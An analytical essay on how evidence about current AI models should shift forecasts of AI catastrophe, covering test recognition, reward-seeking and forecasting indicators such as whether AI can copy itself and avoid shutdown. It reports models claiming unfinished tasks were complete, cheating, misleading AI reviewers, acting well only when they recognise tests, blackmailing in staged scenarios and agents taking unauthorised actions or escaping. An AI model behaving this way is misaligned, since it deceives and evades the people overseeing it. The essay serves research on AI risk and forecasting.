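Anyone who tested the later version with a grader known to reward honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time and thought it more honest than the earlier version. OpenAI did not release these versions, and the findings come from coding tasks, so they don't show how often finished models behave this way. A reward-seeker also isn't necessarily a schemer, since it may pursue good marks for their own sake. But Højmark and colleagues show that training can make behaviour look better in tests while making it depend more on the model's estimate of what the tester wants.

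Models that recognise tests create a similar difficulty. Suppose a bad model misbehaves in 30 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise and never misbehaves in the ones it does. If it recognised none of the tests, it would have only a 3 percent chance of passing ten in a row. If it recognised nine in ten, the chance would be 74 percent, so ten passes would be only weak evidence that a model was good.

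Højmark and colleagues describe models recognising even tests for reward-seeking. One model chose the option that users preferred because it thought graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users wanted.

Leike reports that models recognizing tests had a fairly minor effect on Anthropic's results. The company found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed it. The finished model noticed tests much less often and also behaved better, whereas one would expect it to behave worse if it had been behaving well only because it noticed them. This is good evidence about that model, but Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

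### How well do current models behave?

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that current models behave well. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, disputes this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that they often stopped before finishing a long task, reported it as complete and played down what was missing. On one kind of very hard task, he saw a model cheat well over half the time. When he asked other AIs to review the work, the first model's description of it often misled them.

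In one case, Greenblatt had a model set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed with error messages, but the model told him the job was done. When he found the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model already knew the script had failed. He would call a human colleague who acted like this pathologically dishonest. He doesn't think the models have coherent hidden goals or are sabotaging his work, and some of the failures may be incompetence. He blames training in which graders reward work that looks good, especially where quality is hard to check.

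Leike relies instead on Anthropic's tests, in which one AI tries to lure another into misbehaving in scenarios such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in September 2025 than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. Earlier that year, Leike had been worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well."

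Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also sees improvement. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures. He has not seen very significant scheming or collusion between models, so developers can use some models to monitor others. But he thinks that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved.

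These accounts are compatible because they describe different situations. Anthropic's audits test whether a model will do something plainly wrong under pressure. Greenblatt gives models long, unusual tasks at the limit of their ability, where mistakes are hard to spot, and he acknowledges that most people use them differently. He also suspects that companies improve their models on the measures they have and then report the results. Leike writes that the rate of blackmail and similar behaviour in staged scenarios fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained its models against it. The rate would probably have fallen whether the training improved the models' character or only taught them how to act in such scenarios, so the drop is weak evidence about their character.

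If training taught models to please graders, they would behave well where people can check and worse where they can't, which is roughly what Greenblatt found. His experience supports the worry about reward-seeking but gives little evidence of scheming. He also made predictions that can count against him. He gave a 70 percent chance that, within a year, the problems he describes would be much smaller on tasks like his, and a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. He thought similar problems would very probably persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

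### How much depends on the models?

Good behaviour matters less to a forecast if something other than the models' character will decide the outcome. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

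On this view, the same model could be safe in a hospital that checks its work and dangerous in one that doesn't. A year of good behaviour would be evidence about the model, but it wouldn't show how much power people will give it or whether they can take that power back. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice mistakes, which would make a sudden loss of control less likely whatever the models are like.

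Barak has less confidence in institutions. He thinks the worst news about AI safety is that society isn't ready and shows no sign of becoming so. He thinks this may be the best argument for a pause in AI development, though he doubts that one is feasible or that governments would use the time well. Transformer quotes Greenblatt's view that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. If Greenblatt is right, the models' good behaviour could even raise the risk by leading people to try less.

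### From near-human to superhuman AI

The good behaviour of current models is most informative about the next few generations, which will probably be trained in similar ways. People will also still be able to read much of what those models do. Good behaviour now is much less informative about superhuman AI, whose work people may be unable to check. That is why the author who lowered the estimate of scheming from 25 percent to 15 percent did so only for AIs near the human level.

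In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, Transformer reports. If he changed his estimate only because of evidence, that evidence had a likelihood ratio of between about 0.05 and 0.13, making it far stronger than the 0.53 implied by the change from 25 to 15 percent. His forecast about superhuman AI depends partly on models closer to the human level, because he thinks trustworthy weaker models could help people oversee stronger ones. He has found current models more aligned than he expected.

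How far reassurance about near-human AI should carry over depends on how much help it will be. Suppose the chance that near-human research AIs scheme falls from 25 percent to 15. The table compares someone who expects honest AI researchers to help a little with someone who expects them to solve most of the problem:

| How much honest AI researchers would help | Chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they scheme | Chance if they don't | Overall forecast before | Overall forecast after |
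|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 60% | 30% | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| A great deal | 60% | 5% | 19% | 13% |

Leike is closer to the bottom row. He thinks people can leave aligning superintelligence to a model, provided it is as good as they are at alignment research and they can trust it to do the work. He thinks they could check that work because it would be in their own field. A reader of his essay objected that human science corrects its errors because different people make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Hubinger supports the plan but fears there may not be enough time for it, especially if companies are racing one another. The research would also consist largely of open-ended problems whose answers are hard to check, and Greenblatt found today's models least trustworthy on such problems.

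## How can people agree in advance on which milestones would count?

When Greenblatt criticised current models, he also wrote down how likely he thought they were to improve within a year, so other people can check whether he was right. Few people in the dispute do this. They usually decide what a milestone means after they have seen it. By then, critics of the prediction can call a harmless outcome decisive, its defenders can call it irrelevant, and both can believe they always thought so.

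An *indicator* is an observable event, named in advance, whose occurrence or absence should change a long-run forecast. Naming it early makes forecasters say what they would conclude if the event didn't happen. Their answer is constrained because today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later.

### How much is an indicator worth?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe this century. They think an indicator has a 20 percent chance of occurring by 2030, and that it would raise their forecast to 30 percent. That possibility contributes a fifth of 30, or 6 points, to the original 10 percent. The other four-fifths must contribute the remaining 4 points, so the forecast must fall to 5 percent if the indicator doesn't occur.

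The absence of an event is informative only if the event had a realistic chance of happening. If the indicator had only a 2 percent chance of occurring, it would contribute 0.6 points, and the forecast would fall only to 9.6 percent if it did not occur.

The *value of information* of an indicator is how much a forecaster expects their forecast to change once they know whether it occurred:

| Chance that the indicator occurs | Forecast if it occurs | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change | Share of a perfect answer's value |
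|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points | 14% |
| 2% | 30% | 9.6% | 0.8 points | 1% |

The last column uses a measure from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. It compares each indicator with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. If a forecast moves from p to q, the forecaster gains this much information:

q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

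For the first indicator, this comes to 0.154 if it occurs and 0.017 if it doesn't, for a probability-weighted average of 0.044. That is 14 percent of the oracle's value, which would be 0.325. The logarithms give more weight to changes in small probabilities, such as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which doubles the risk even though it is smaller in percentage points than a rise from 15 to 18 percent.

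### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find indicators that would matter to both sides of the AI dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks on the problem. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, recommended by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. They argued online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other side's views.

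Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. The sceptics had little to do with even the worried group's small drop, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4.

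Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. Adversarial collaborations often don't change people's beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had tried one reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and the rest said it was complicated. *Risk Analysis* published the AI study in December 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists the issue.

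The participants proposed more than 30 events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how likely each was and how it would change their forecasts. Some popular topics had no value as evidence for the median member of either group. These included rapid growth of the American economy and a law requiring companies to test AI before release.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic called Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent. She gave a 15 percent chance both that AI would be behind most of the costliest cyberattacks by 2030 and that a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her forecast would stay at 3 percent whether or not this happened, so if she is consistent, she can't treat such attacks as a sign of coming catastrophe or their absence as a sign of safety.

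The most informative indicator for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's median forecast would fall to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic's forecast would not change. An indicator like this is a poor way to settle a public dispute because it doesn't specify what evidence would persuade the researchers.

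### Can AI copy itself and avoid shutdown?

One indicator stood out as likely to bring the two groups closer together. It was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves without human help, could acquire the resources they needed, and could avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. Evaluators would have to show this in the real world or in a close simulation.

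| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they don't | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The worried group's forecasts don't average to the 25 percent it started with because the medians come from different people. Its members also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One would raise their forecast by ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while others would be relieved that evaluators had caught it in time. A negative finding was easier to interpret because it would mean that AI had advanced for years without showing these abilities, which would make the group somewhat less worried.

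The indicator would therefore narrow the gap mainly if the result were harmless, meaning that evaluators did not find the abilities. The sceptics would multiply their forecast by ten if evaluators did find them, but they thought such a finding very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried participant whose forecast is 22.9 percent and a sceptic whose forecast is 0.2 percent. A negative result would lower the worried participant's forecast to 19.4 percent, while a positive one would raise it to 30.5 percent and widen the gap. The sceptic's forecast would barely change either way. The researchers calculated that the pair should expect their 22.7-point gap to shrink by about 5 percent, to about 21.5 points.

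That is a small improvement for the best indicators anyone could find, but there are reasons not to expect much more. A lot could happen in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100. Also, someone who now puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate above 1 percent.

Evaluators had not clearly settled the matter by late 2026. METR based its warning about rogue deployments on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which it concluded that agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust. This is evidence that agents lacked the third ability, avoiding shutdown, though METR was not trying to score the 2023 indicator. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

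Other tests cover parts of the same problem. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself across computers. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Such actions show that control can fail, but an agent that breaks a rule may still be unable to survive an attempt to shut it down.

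A negative result in 2030 would also be weaker evidence if evaluators couldn't examine the right models. METR let companies withdraw silently from its 2026 assessment before they approved the release of their private information. If a company with alarming results could do the same in 2030, the report could be reassuring only because that company's results were missing.

People can also disagree about what a milestone's wording means. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found parts of it confusing and thought one condition would be much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware. Another of the study's indicators was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it hacked something or otherwise sought power. After the Hugging Face break-in, people could disagree about whether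 stopping escaped agents counts as disabling the system.

### Looking for better indicators

The institute also tested whether interviews with experts could produce more informative indicators than the ones people usually discuss. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person named events that would substantially change their forecast of human extinction from AI. A *conditional tree* links such events in branches to show which event would matter by 2050 if another had happened by 2030.

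The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their minds. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question.

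| Event | Where the question came from | Share of a perfect answer's value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic freedoms or access to their assets, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
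| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
| An effort to align superintelligent AI succeeds | Forecasting website | 0.28% |
| AI passes a strict version of the Turing test | Forecasting website | 0.27% |

The second event has several precise definitions. For example, it would occur if AI systems in some country prevented at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. People can argue about whether that is the best threshold, but they should be able to agree on whether AI has crossed it.

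The improvement sounds larger than it is because the popular questions had so little value. Even the best event for 2030 had less than 4 percent of an oracle's value. The highest-scoring event is itself a disaster, so people would have lost much of the chance to act on the warning by the time it occurred. Earlier indicators leave more time to act but are usually less informative about the final outcome.

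All eight people who scored the questions were relatively sceptical about extinction. They tended to care most about concrete harms, and cared less than the experts did about whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that participants made some difficult estimates very quickly. They suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they expected to.

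### Could a small disaster make things safer?

The experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction more than twice as likely if a *warning shot* occurred, meaning an alarming incident short of the final catastrophe. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum didn't think it was obvious that a warning shot would raise the risk. It would suggest that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also frighten governments and companies into taking precautions, and either effect could be larger.

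The earlier collaboration gives this objection some support. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same participants twice about two AI disasters within three years, the second of which would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion in damage. The worried group's median chance of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37 percent when participants spent about ten minutes on the forecast, and 17 percent when they spent about an hour. The 17 percent was lower than the 23 percent they would give if the disasters didn't happen. The sceptics' figure rose from 0.3 percent to 1.3 percent with the longer forecast.

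Two people can agree on which event to watch for and still disagree about whether it should raise their forecast of catastrophe. They can avoid this by treating the disaster and the response as separate indicators. The highest-scoring event in the conditional trees study partly does this, because it requires both large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response. An effective response to the same deaths might lead to a lower forecast.

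The Hugging Face break-in, a much smaller warning shot, did prompt a response. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a legal group sued OpenAI in September to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. At a hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told the same hearing that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done. The incident drew attention to the problem, but a lawsuit and a hearing don't yet show that it made another escape less likely.

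### Does being right about 2025 earn trust about 2100?

The institute has left open how much people should trust a group's forecast for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030. Some evidence comes from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts predicted both near-term events and long-run dangers.

When the institute scored the near-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The four AI results that occurred were high scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7 percent, according to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given the gold medal by 2025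 a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and a combined ratio somewhere above that range is more reasonable than 65 to 1.

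Even that ratio is about the speed of progress, which is only part of the disagreement over catastrophe. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important thinking by 2100 at 90 percent, and the worried group put it at 88. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone.

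Suppose a sceptic gives a 5 percent chance that AI will be able to overpower humanity by 2100, and a 2 percent chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe if it can. The overall risk is then 0.1 percent. If rapid progress persuades the sceptic to raise the first figure to 50 percent, the risk becomes 1 percent, which is ten times higher but still far below the worried group's 20 percent. Closing the rest of the gap would take evidence about what such AI would do and how well people could defend themselves.

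An impressive achievement can also be weak evidence about danger. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, while the worried group gave 10 percent. The worried group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and 24 percent if it didn't. The sceptics' median was about 0.1 percent either way.

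The tournament's results therefore give people some reason to trust its experts more about the pace of AI, and less reason to trust them about extinction. Near-term accuracy is most useful when the near-term forecast tests the belief behind the long-run one. For example, someone might predict that training will make models hide their mistakes and that this habit will eventually lead to catastrophe. If the first prediction comes true, that person should gain some credibility on the second, but much less from a correct guess about a mathematics competition.

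### Are the probabilities too poorly grounded?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on similar past cases, on a well-tested theory or on personal judgment. There are no past cases of AI causing extinction, and no theory predicts it the way the laws of motion predict an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can measure how accurate it is for an event of this kind. A paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also argues that such probabilities are poorly grounded.

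The collaboration's final forecasts support the objection. After eight weeks, the worried group's median forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. A government that spent in proportion to the risk would get very different advice from the two groups. Calculating the value of information more precisely can't fix this, because the calculation uses the same uncertain forecasts.

Comparing likelihoods avoids part of the problem. Instead of estimating the chance of catastrophe, people can ask how much more likely an indicator would be if the danger were real. The likelihood ratios implied by the forecasts of Rosenberg and colleagues' pair are surprisingly close:

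| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Initial forecast of catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| Likelihood ratio if evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Likelihood ratio if they don't | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Their initial forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100, but their ratios for a positive finding differ by only about a third. Both consider it evidence of danger, though not strong evidence. Someone who refuses to put any probability on extinction could still judge whether the finding would be more likely in a dangerous world.

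The ratios are also personal judgments, so the objection still partly applies to them. And a government can't decide whether to act from a ratio alone. A finding that doubles the odds could raise a risk from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10 percent to 18. A cheap precaution may be worthwhile at most of the starting probabilities that reasonable people defend, but the starting probability matters much more for an expensive one, and that is where Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is hardest to avoid.

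### Writing a warning that can fail

A person can raise an alarm about an unlikely danger and still let a harmless milestone count against it, by following these steps:

1. State the core claim and the rival view, including what would make the rival view true.
2. Name an observable event, a deadline and someone to judge whether the event occurred. Say how the judge would find out, and what happens if they can't get access.
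3. Estimate how likely the event is under each view. If the estimates are nearly equal, choose another event.
4. Write down the forecast for each possible result, and check that the two average to today's forecast.
5. List the auxiliary assumptions and expected precautions, with rough probabilities, so that nobody can invent an excuse afterwards.
6. Publish all of this, and ask an opponent to do the same before anyone knows the result.

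Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2050. She chooses this milestone: by the end of 2028, an independent evaluator shows that a widely available model can copy itself to rented computers and keep running for a week while people try to stop it. She thinks this has a 60 percent chance if her warning is right and about a 16 percent chance if it is wrong, or about 20 percent overall. The result counts only if evaluators have had at least a month to test the leading models without the safeguards that would stop the models from trying.

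If an evaluator finds such a model, her forecast should rise to about 30 percent. If the evaluators get their month and find none, it should fall to about 5 percent. She can still believe that a later model will be dangerous, but she agreed in advance that this milestone would halve her forecast. A sceptic who thinks the event is equally likely under both views should publish that too. He couldn't then cite its absence in 2029 as evidence that AI is safe.
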